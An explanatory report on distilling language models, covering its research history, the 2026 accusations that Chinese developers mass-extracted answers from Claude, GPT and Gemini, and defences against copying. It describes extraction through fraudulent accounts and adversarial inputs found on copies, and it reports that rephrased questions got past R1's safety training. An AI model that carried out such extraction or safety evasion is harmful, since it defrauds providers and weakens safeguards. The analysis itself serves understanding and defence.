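The sum has too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word sentences. Kim and Rush replaced the sum with a single translation, the most likely one that a search could find. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, describes the same method, in which the teacher translates the training sentences and the student trains on the results.

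Their teacher, which translated English into German, had 221 million parameters, and their student had 84 million. They scored translations with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The teacher scored 19.5. The student scored 17.6 after ordinary training, 17.7 when it also learned from the teacher's confidence scores for each word, and 19.0 when it learned from the teacher's translations.

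Text probably worked better than scores here because the teacher scored each word of a human translation. The student learned what the teacher would have written next in someone else's sentence, but never saw the teacher complete a sentence of its own. The same difference helps explain the mathematics experiment in the previous section, where a student recovered 96% of the teacher's added skill from written solutions and 56% from full scores on the questions.

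A long answer also makes a hard problem easier to learn. Suppose the question is 17 × 24. A student that receives only "408" has to learn to produce the answer in one step. A written solution gives 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. Each step is easy to learn, and the student can reuse it in other problems. When the student later writes out its own solution, each result becomes part of the input for the next step.

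### Copying translation services

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied three commercial translation services that returned only text. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran, and trained a new network on each service's German output. The copies scored 31.5, 32.4 and 27.6 BLEU, compared with 32.0, 32.9 and 27.8 for the originals. On transcripts of talks, which differ from the news sentences in the queries, the copies scored within 0.9 BLEU of the originals. The team estimated that the data for a copy could cost as little as $10.

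They also copied Google's translation from Nepali, for which far fewer human translations exist. Google's system scored 22.1, the copy 22.0 and the best public system 15.1, so the copy gained something from Google's answers that public data had not supplied.

The copies resembled their originals in their specific outputs as well as in quality. In a trial with the team's own models, the outputs of two networks trained on the same human translations scored 62.1 for similarity, while those of a copy and its original scored up to 70.5. The team could also search a copy for inputs that would mislead the original. For example, changing 100°F to 102°F in one sentence made Google's service translate the temperature as 22°C.

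Translation suits this method because it is a single task, and the copier can collect millions of ordinary sentences as queries. A chatbot answers questions about anything, so queries that cover one topic well leave out most others.

### The manner of ChatGPT

In 2023 several teams fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on text from OpenAI's models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Stanford's Alpaca was one of the first such imitations. The developers of another, Vicuna, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

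In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training their own imitations of ChatGPT. They started from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, and trained them on up to 150 million tokens from conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online and a public collection of its answers. About 70 paid raters compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

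The team also gave the models standard tests of knowledge, problem solving and programming. The imitations scored no better than their starting models on any of these tests, and sometimes scored worse. Training on more imitation text did not improve the scores, but using a larger starting model did. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

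| Training text from ChatGPT | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

The raters were so impressed because the imitations copied ChatGPT's style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA used a list 13% of the time before imitation training. The imitation with the most training did so 81% of the time, nearly as often as ChatGPT itself, which used a list 83% of the time when asked again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation explained a machine-learning method with the same layout and confidence as ChatGPT but got every point wrong.

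The raters were not experts, and the team had removed programming questions because the raters could not check them. The imitations' high ratings are therefore weak evidence that their answers were true. The poor test results are more reliable, but they apply to copies trained on ordinary conversation, which contains answers and explanations but little of the work needed to reach them.

### What reasoning traces changed

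DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that writes long reasoning traces before it answers. DeepSeek produced this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and a program rewards correct answers. The model answers each question 16 times. An answer with reward r then gets the weight

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

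If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training makes each correct answer more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn 0, so the model learns nothing from the question.

In an early version of the model, this training raised accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. DeepSeek then used the finished model, R1, to produce 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six openly published models on them, without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME, on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and on LiveCodeBench (programming).

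| Model | AIME 2024 | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
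| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so small differences in that column mean little, but the gains from distillation are far too large to be chance. In tests by Wani and colleagues, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama solved 10% of the AIME problems, and the distilled version solved five times as many.

DeepSeek also tried to get the same result without a teacher. It gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. That model scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on programming, compared with 72.6% and 57.2% for the student that had learned from R1's text. The student's advantage depends on a costly stage of training already done on a much larger model, and copying is attractive because the copier doesn't have to repeat that stage.

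Wani and colleagues estimate that such distillation takes 2,000 times less computation than pre-training, but they assume 750 tokens per example. That is probably far too low, since R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on one set of competition questions. Even with ten times as many tokens, distillation would take about 200 times less computation than pre-training. About 97% of the computation for distillation goes into running the teacher, and a copier would buy the teacher's answers instead of doing that part itself.

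### Traces compared with bare answers

The DeepSeek experiments don't separate the value of the traces from that of their final answers. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared the two using commercial models. They tested a student with about 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B, on the school problems of GSM8K and the harder competition problems of MATH.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
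|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On GSM8K, traces were worth about 50 percentage points more than answers alone. On MATH they added between 1 and 5 points.

The commercial services did not reveal their models' full reasoning. Allouah and colleagues describe the outputs in this experiment as summaries, which seem to have been enough for the gain on GSM8K. When they compared formats, summaries helped the student less than full traces but generally more than answers alone.

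The choice of teacher mattered surprisingly little. With full traces from an open 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the same student reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, about as well as students of the commercial models. The scores were probably limited by the student or the number of examples, since each of the team's training sets contained only about 5,000 problems. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, with a different starting model and 800,000 examples, solved 83.9% of a 500-problem selection from MATH.

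Traces help more with some tasks than with others. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 answers from a 14-billion-parameter one. The student solved 67.8% of the same 500 MATH problems when the training answers included the working, and 31.4% when Jiang had removed it. Removing the explanations from programming answers did no harm, presumably because a program already shows its steps.

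The drop to 31.4% may partly reflect damage from training on bare answers. Jiang's student was already a capable assistant before the experiment, and thousands of bare answers may have taught it to stop showing its work. If so, the traces contributed less than the full 36-point difference.

### New ability or latent ability

Traces may give the student an ability it lacked, or they may bring out one that it acquired in pre-training but seldom used. The evidence so far supports both accounts. In the second case, a small number of traces is enough to copy the ability, but only if the student already has most of it.

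Gudibande and colleagues favoured the second account. They saw pre-training as the main source of a model's knowledge, and fine-tuning as a light way of getting the model to use it. Their result with 6,000 factual questions fits this view well. ChatGPT had written those questions to resemble the test, and they can't have contained many of the facts needed to answer it, yet fine-tuning on them raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27. The model must already have contained most of the additional answers, and fine-tuning must mainly have trained it to give them in the expected form.

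The low starting scores in the GSM8K experiment suggest something similar. A language model that has only been pre-trained has learned to continue text, and often doesn't answer questions in a form that can be graded. The score of 0.76% probably reflects this as much as a lack of arithmetic. The student that reached 3.43% had learned to give a number, but had to do so without writing out any steps.

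Results from small sets of traces strengthen this argument. Nie and colleagues raised the student's GSM8K score from 4.0% to 43.0% with 2,000 written solutions of a few hundred tokens each, less than a million tokens in total. Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the student's family, was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens. The solutions alone could hardly have taught the student English, arithmetic and how to combine them.

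Some models also learn to reason without any traces. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before the first commercial reasoning model appeared, so its pre-training can't have included traces from one. After reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, while an ordinary fine-tuned version solved 7.9%. It also solved 18.1% of the 2025 problems, which did not exist when Alibaba trained it.

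Other results are harder to explain as latent ability. The translation copies were trained from scratch, so they learned German entirely from English sentences and the services' translations of them. The two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models started from the same base model, and the one trained on R1's text scored 25.6 points higher on AIME than the one trained with reinforcement learning. A trace can show the student a method it would almost never have tried, while reinforcement learning can strengthen only the kinds of solution a model already finds occasionally.

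That comparison isn't conclusive, because traces may just bring out the same ability more quickly. A longer or better run of reinforcement learning might have closed some of the gap. The evidence from weak starting models is also mixed. DeepSeek reports that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of two of its early models, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on traces reached 28.9%. But reinforcement learning did improve Qwen2-Math-7B, which had been trained on mathematics, so what a model has already learned seems to matter as well as its size.

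Both accounts are probably right, but at different scales. A few thousand traces mostly bring out abilities the student already has, while millions of examples can build a skill from nothing, as they did in translation. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples fall in between, and its results don't show how much of the students' gain was new ability. An experiment could settle this by training students on varying numbers of traces for a skill known to be absent from their pre-training.

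### What text leaves out

A reasoning skill appears in nearly every trace, so the student is trained on it thousands of times, whereas a fact appears only if somebody asks about it. To copy all of a large model's information about minor composers, for example, the copier would have to ask about each composer, because learning one composer's birthplace doesn't help with the next.

The DeepSeek students show signs of this. The 1.5-billion-parameter student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scored 16 points lower on the science questions, which depend more on knowledge. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student was slightly behind the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on AIME and slightly ahead in science, as one would expect if knowledge depends more on the size of the student. But the science questions also require a lot of reasoning, so they are an imperfect test of how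 well a student knows rare facts.

Training a student model to state facts it has not already learned can make it less reliable. Gudibande and colleagues warn that it may learn to guess, giving invented answers in the same confident tone as true ones.

The student also copies the teacher's degree of certainty poorly. Kim and Rush found that a student trained on its teacher's translations put an average of 16.9% of its probability on its top translation, compared with 0.9% for the same network after ordinary training. The student also gave human translations much less probability than the ordinarily trained network did, even though its own translations were better. Kim and Rush had removed the variety from the training text by always picking a top translation.

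Nie and colleagues' results from 2026 also show that a student can gain skill from a teacher without closely matching its probabilities. On Wikipedia text, the student that had learned from written solutions gave the teacher's likely next tokens, on average, about 1.6 times less probability than the teacher did. For a student trained on the teacher's full scores for Wikipedia text, the factor was 1.03, but that student had gained just 15% of the teacher's mathematical skill. Neither experiment measured calibration, but a student whose probabilities are far from the teacher's can't be assumed to share its calibration.

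A model trained on another model's text learns to refuse requests if that text contains refusals. Gudibande's imitation models produced less toxic text as they were trained on more of ChatGPT's output, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Someone who collects only solutions to mathematics problems gets no refusals to train the copy on.

Some of a service's safeguards are also outside the model. DeepSeek's service runs a keyword filter and then has a second model review suspicious conversations. On 1,120 test questions about sensitive topics, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without the filter and 8.5% with it. When the team rephrased the questions to get around the model's training, the figures were 85.9% and 4.3%. A student trained on R1's answers would not inherit the filter. At best, it could learn to imitate the filter's refusals, if the copier kept them in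 the training set.

### Learning from the student's own attempts

A student that trains only on its teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. When it writes on its own, a mistake puts it in a situation that the training text didn't cover, which makes further errors more likely. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the training text. The teacher then gives its probabilities for each token the student chose, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

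Nie and colleagues cite two such methods from 2024, GKD by Agarwal and colleagues and MiniLLM by Gu and colleagues. MiniLLM also changes the measure of error. Suppose there are two good ways to continue a solution, A and B, and one bad one, C. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. A small student may be unable to match this exactly, and might end up in either of two states:

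| Student | A | B | C | Error, averaged over the teacher's text | Error, averaged over the student's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The error for a token is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, the one from the model that wrote the text divided by the one from the other model. Ordinary training on the teacher's text favours the spread-out student, which makes the mistake C a third of the time. Averaging the error over the student's text instead favours the narrow student, which has learned only one method but almost always uses it correctly.

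This method may be hard for a copier to use because it requires the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher didn't write, and several leading services no longer return these. The copier also needs fresh answers from the teacher throughout training, not a stored collection. Without the probabilities, the copier could ask the teacher to grade or correct each of the copy's attempts in words. Gudibande and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 2023 but did not test it.

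In mathematics and programming, a program can check the student's answers, so after training on traces, a copier can continue with reinforcement learning without the original. DeepSeek skipped this step for its six students but wrote that it could improve them substantially.

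## How effective has copying been against the largest models?

Chinese developers appear to have collected huge numbers of answers from leading American models, and some have certainly trained models on such answers. The effect on their best models is much less clear. Outside observers estimate that the benefit was several months of progress, but they have little evidence. No model suspected of being trained this way has yet matched the best American models in every area.

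### The accusations

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that outsiders were distilling their models without permission. OpenAI told US lawmakers about "ongoing efforts to free-ride" by Chinese companies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026). Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reported that Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

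Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies got access through resellers and accounts opened under false identities. Their requests concentrated on programming, using software tools and multi-step tasks.

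Anthropic's later figures were far larger. In June, it accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million and gave new figures for four other companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
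|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies for training. In one ten-day period, it said, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using its Kimi model. If this is right, those exchanges may be more useful for training than the same number of invented ones. Copies of image classifiers improved most when the queries resembled the original's real task, and paying customers' requests closely resemble what Claude normally receives.

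On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

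### The replies

China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day, in a statement translated in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry called the accusations baseless and distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It also said Washington was applying a double standard, because American developers' own reports show them distilling Chinese models. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

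The Chinese state newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence. Their account of DeepSeek lists 12 American models and nine skills that the company supposedly copied, but doesn't explain how the agencies identified them.

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that several leading Chinese developers denied owing their progress to distillation.

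Distillation is common in many countries and is not itself illegal, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from November 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using a model's output to build a competing model, so a customer who does this may be breaking a contract. The alleged use of stolen payment cards and login details is a separate issue from distillation. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House official who accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale copying in April, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, according to LawAI, a group that studies AI law.

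Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helps build the open Olmo models, argued in *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, that the phrase "distillation attack" will give a bad name to a technique that academics and small companies need. He still wanted American companies to stop outsiders from using tricks to extract information that their services shouldn't reveal.

Some people also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on text they took from the internet for free. For this reason, few Chinese researchers think it is wrong to train on American models, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This argument concerns the fairness of copying rather than its effectiveness.

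### Collecting answers and training on them

Judging the accusations requires knowing whether the companies collected answers, whether they trained on them, and how much the training improved their models. Most of the published evidence is about collection.

The owner of a model can see who sends requests and what they ask. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms, and had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Outsiders can't check these records, and deciding which exchanges count as distillation takes judgment. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the 16 million exchanges as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts".

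Some of the traffic may have been ordinary work. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that MiniMax also used Anthropic's programming assistant to develop its own software, and Anthropic said Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems. Such use could speed up a company's research even if none of the answers entered its training data.

A model's owner can't see a copier's training runs, but sometimes finds clues in the copier's requests. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning in a fixed format and turned the results into training examples for its Qwen models. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, then used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company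 collecting training data would have reason to switch, but so would one that simply preferred the better model.

Reuters found evidence independent of the accusers by reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, The Straits Times reports. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, found similar accounts in Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. These documents show that the practice is widespread, but not what went into the companies' best models.

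The agencies did make claims about specific leading models, but the dates in their claim about DeepSeek are inconsistent. They said DeepSeek used the outputs of 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, before at least eight of the 12 existed, and two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant the updated versions, but the full list can't apply to the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

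### Traces in a model's writing

Another approach is to look for signs of the teacher in the student's text. Every language model overuses certain words and phrases. An analyst can list the ones each model uses far more often than other models do, then draw a family tree that places models with similar lists close together. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes one such tree. It seemed to show DeepSeek switching from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, though Epoch was unsure how much weight to give this. The Hindustan Times also reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT.

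A resemblance between two models doesn't prove that one company deliberately collected the other's outputs. People post chatbot answers online, so a model can come to resemble another by training on ordinary web pages. Two companies can also buy training examples from the same supplier. Epoch AI mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models may have trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

If Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, someone testing those companies' online services might have received Claude's own answers and mistaken them for those of a copy. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem because the requests can't be forwarded.

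### Counting the tokens

The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of how much text the copiers collected. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be

16,000,000 × 5,000 = 80,000,000,000

or 80 billion tokens. Lambert assumed longer exchanges of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and arrived at 150 to 400 billion. The table compares the 5,000-token estimates with the sizes of some known training sets.

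| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, reported in February | 0.75 billion |
| R1's answers used to train DeepSeek's six students | about 4 billion |
| Fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3 | 20 billion |
| All 16 million exchanges reported in February | 80 billion |
| All 190 million exchanges reported in September | 950 billion |
| Pre-training text for Qwen3 | 36,000 billion |

The 80 billion tokens are about 0.2% of what Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen3, so they couldn't replace pre-training. But they are 20 times as much text as DeepSeek used for its six students, some of which acquired most of R1's skill in competition mathematics. Lambert thought the larger amounts could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, which is all the training after pre-training.

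In February he judged DeepSeek's share negligible, which was reasonable for 150,000 exchanges. By July, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek was generating 80 times as many in two weeks. Judgments of the effect based on the February figures are therefore out of date.

The later total is also a less certain measure of training text. Alibaba's campaign involved long programming tasks, which could exceed 5,000 tokens per exchange. But Z.ai used most of its three million exchanges to tidy up reasoning traces it already had, and a request to grade an answer may produce only a few words.

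Buying this much text isn't expensive. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 80 billion tokens would cost $1.2 million, and 950 billion would cost about $14 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek extracted. The copier mainly saves the much larger amount that the American companies spent on making their models able to produce the answers it copies.

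### What the answers can supply

The collected answers can give a student thousands of worked examples of a particular skill, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. Copiers have reason to concentrate on skills their own models lack. Lambert noted that a company without its own training process for some task can improve very quickly by distilling from whichever model does that task best. He also warned that researchers have often seen a particular teacher make a student worse for no obvious reason.

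Large-scale reinforcement learning is harder to copy because the student has to learn from its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that most recent gains in ability come from this stage. On this view, distilled examples serve mainly as a "cold start" that gets the model solving enough problems for reinforcement learning to build on.

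The developer thinks Chinese companies could manage without the examples. They could sample many answers from their own models, keep the correct ones, train on those and repeat, though this takes more computation. They could also pay experts to write solutions, as American companies do. The early version of R1 learned to reason without worked solutions of either kind. According to the blog post, developers more often struggle to build varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on, and to score its attempts reliably.

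Distillation and reinforcement learning overlap more than this argument implies. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers against lists of criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in the student's own training. For example, a program can't easily judge whether a legal summary is clear, but Claude can give each attempt a mark out of ten. Training on these marks moves the student's own writing towards Claude's standards. Lambert doubted that DeepSeek had used Claude in this way during training, because its requests were spread over too many accounts. Anthropic also described copiers who used Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks, which the Zyphra developer says a company has to build for itself.

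Distilled examples may also give reinforcement learning a better starting point, since DeepSeek's student trained on R1's text did far better than a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone.

### How much of the progress copying explains

An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Straits Times article gives no figures from either side.

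The best evidence would come from training the same model twice, with and without the American models' answers. Only the developers could do this, and none has published such a test for a leading model. Anthropic said its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the copiers collected, including in fields that the exchanges hardly mentioned, but it published no numbers. The security agencies argued that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns showed that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy. The campaigns are good evidence that the companies valued the data, but they don't show how much the companies gained from it.

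*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published by ChinaTalk, describes an estimate of the gain from distillation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. By IFP's count, the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. From the historical relation between computing power and ability, IFP expected this to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

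If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, these figures imply that gaining 6.5 months is equivalent to having four times as much computing power. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each one is worth 3.25 months, and 6.5 months is worth two. Epoch AI similarly guessed that distillation could reduce the computation a company needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

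The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on DeepSeek's six students. The computation saved also varies widely by test. Epoch found that matching the students through ordinary training would take several times more pre-training computation on graduate-level science questions, and at least hundreds of times more on mathematics. To estimate the effect on general ability, Epoch used Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch treated the sixfold saving as an upper bound.

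IFP's figures also seem to leave little room for ways of catching up other than copying. Subtracting the 6.5 months attributed to distillation from an expected lead of 13 months leaves 6.5, and Chinese models have trailed by about seven. Chinese developers can read published research, hire people who know what worked elsewhere, and wait a few months to buy the same training tasks at a much lower price. If these account for part of the recovered time, distillation accounts for less of it, unless the expected lead was longer than 13 months. ChinaTalk's writer thinks all these methods together save somewhat more than 6.5 months.

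Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, gave a similar estimate in the Hindustan Times. The article puts Chinese models three to six months behind, and Khan thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Lambert was more sceptical, writing in February that he wouldn't call Claude's answers a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training. He also doubted anyone could easily measure the effect in months.

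In July 2026, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its AI division to distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media reported that he thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make Claude hard to overtake. Another report said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The Hindustan Times reports that he acknowledged ByteDance was falling behind as a result. Zhang can see ByteDance's internal results, so his acknowledgement suggests that distillation matters in practice, although it doesn't show how much.

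### Has any copy caught up?

No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index of general ability since 2023. Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. By another Epoch AI count, models with openly published weights, many of them Chinese, were an average of four months behind the best closed models in early 2026.

These figures may understate the real lag because Epoch dates each model by its public release, and American companies sometimes use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk adds about two months to account for this.

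Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably the closest that copying has come to matching the largest models. In July 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If so, the copy ranked only a little below its original. In a report from the same month, however, Anthropic said that the campaigns it had attributed to Chinese companies targeted its Opus models, which are less capable than Fable. By September, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth.

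A copy can match or beat its original in a single field. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House claimed that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. This is plausible because a student model can learn from several teachers and then train further without them. Lambert pointed out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus. He believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from Opus.

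These rankings all measure task accuracy. Nobody seems to have measured the fidelity of the leading Chinese models to Claude or GPT. It isn't clear which model to compare them with, because the agencies listed 18 different teachers for Moonshot alone. The Chinese models are better described as independently built, with copied skills, than as copies of any one original.

They also provide little evidence about how small a copy can be, because the companies mainly want to catch up and have no reason to make their best models tiny. Epoch AI used OpenAI's "mini" models as a guide to what an owner can achieve by distilling its own models. The mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.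 According to the Epoch article, it would be surprising if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

By November 2026 the Chinese models seemed to be falling further behind. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware reported that the lag might have grown from between three and six months to as much as nine. Three changes could have contributed. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against copying the month before, the US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do relatively badly. Because these changes came so close together, it is unclear how much of the wider gap was due to the loss of Claude's answers.

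## Can a provider make its answers less useful for copying?

As far as anyone has shown, a provider can make its answers less useful for copying only to a limited extent. It can return less information, alter its answers, or watch for customers who seem to be collecting training data. Each option can make the service worse for honest users, for example by reducing detail, accuracy or access. Simple adjustments by the copier have mostly undone the protection from altered answers. Providers report more success with hiding reasoning and blocking suspicious customers, but their figures don't measure whether the copies have become worse.

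### Shorter, reworded and wrong answers

The simplest defences change an answer after the model has written it. Jiang tested nine of them, including the removal of working described earlier, using the same teacher, student and questions each time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 500 MATH problems. The last column, derived from the losses Jiang reports, shows the accuracy honest users would get.

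| Defence | Student | Answers to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 72.2 |
| Deliberate errors in 30% of answers | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 68.2 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 12.6 |

Paraphrasing the teacher's answers did not protect against copying, and it reduced the share of the teacher's programs that worked from 98.8% to about 87%. Deliberate errors hurt honest users far more than the student. Their main effect on the student was to lower its conversation rating from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10.

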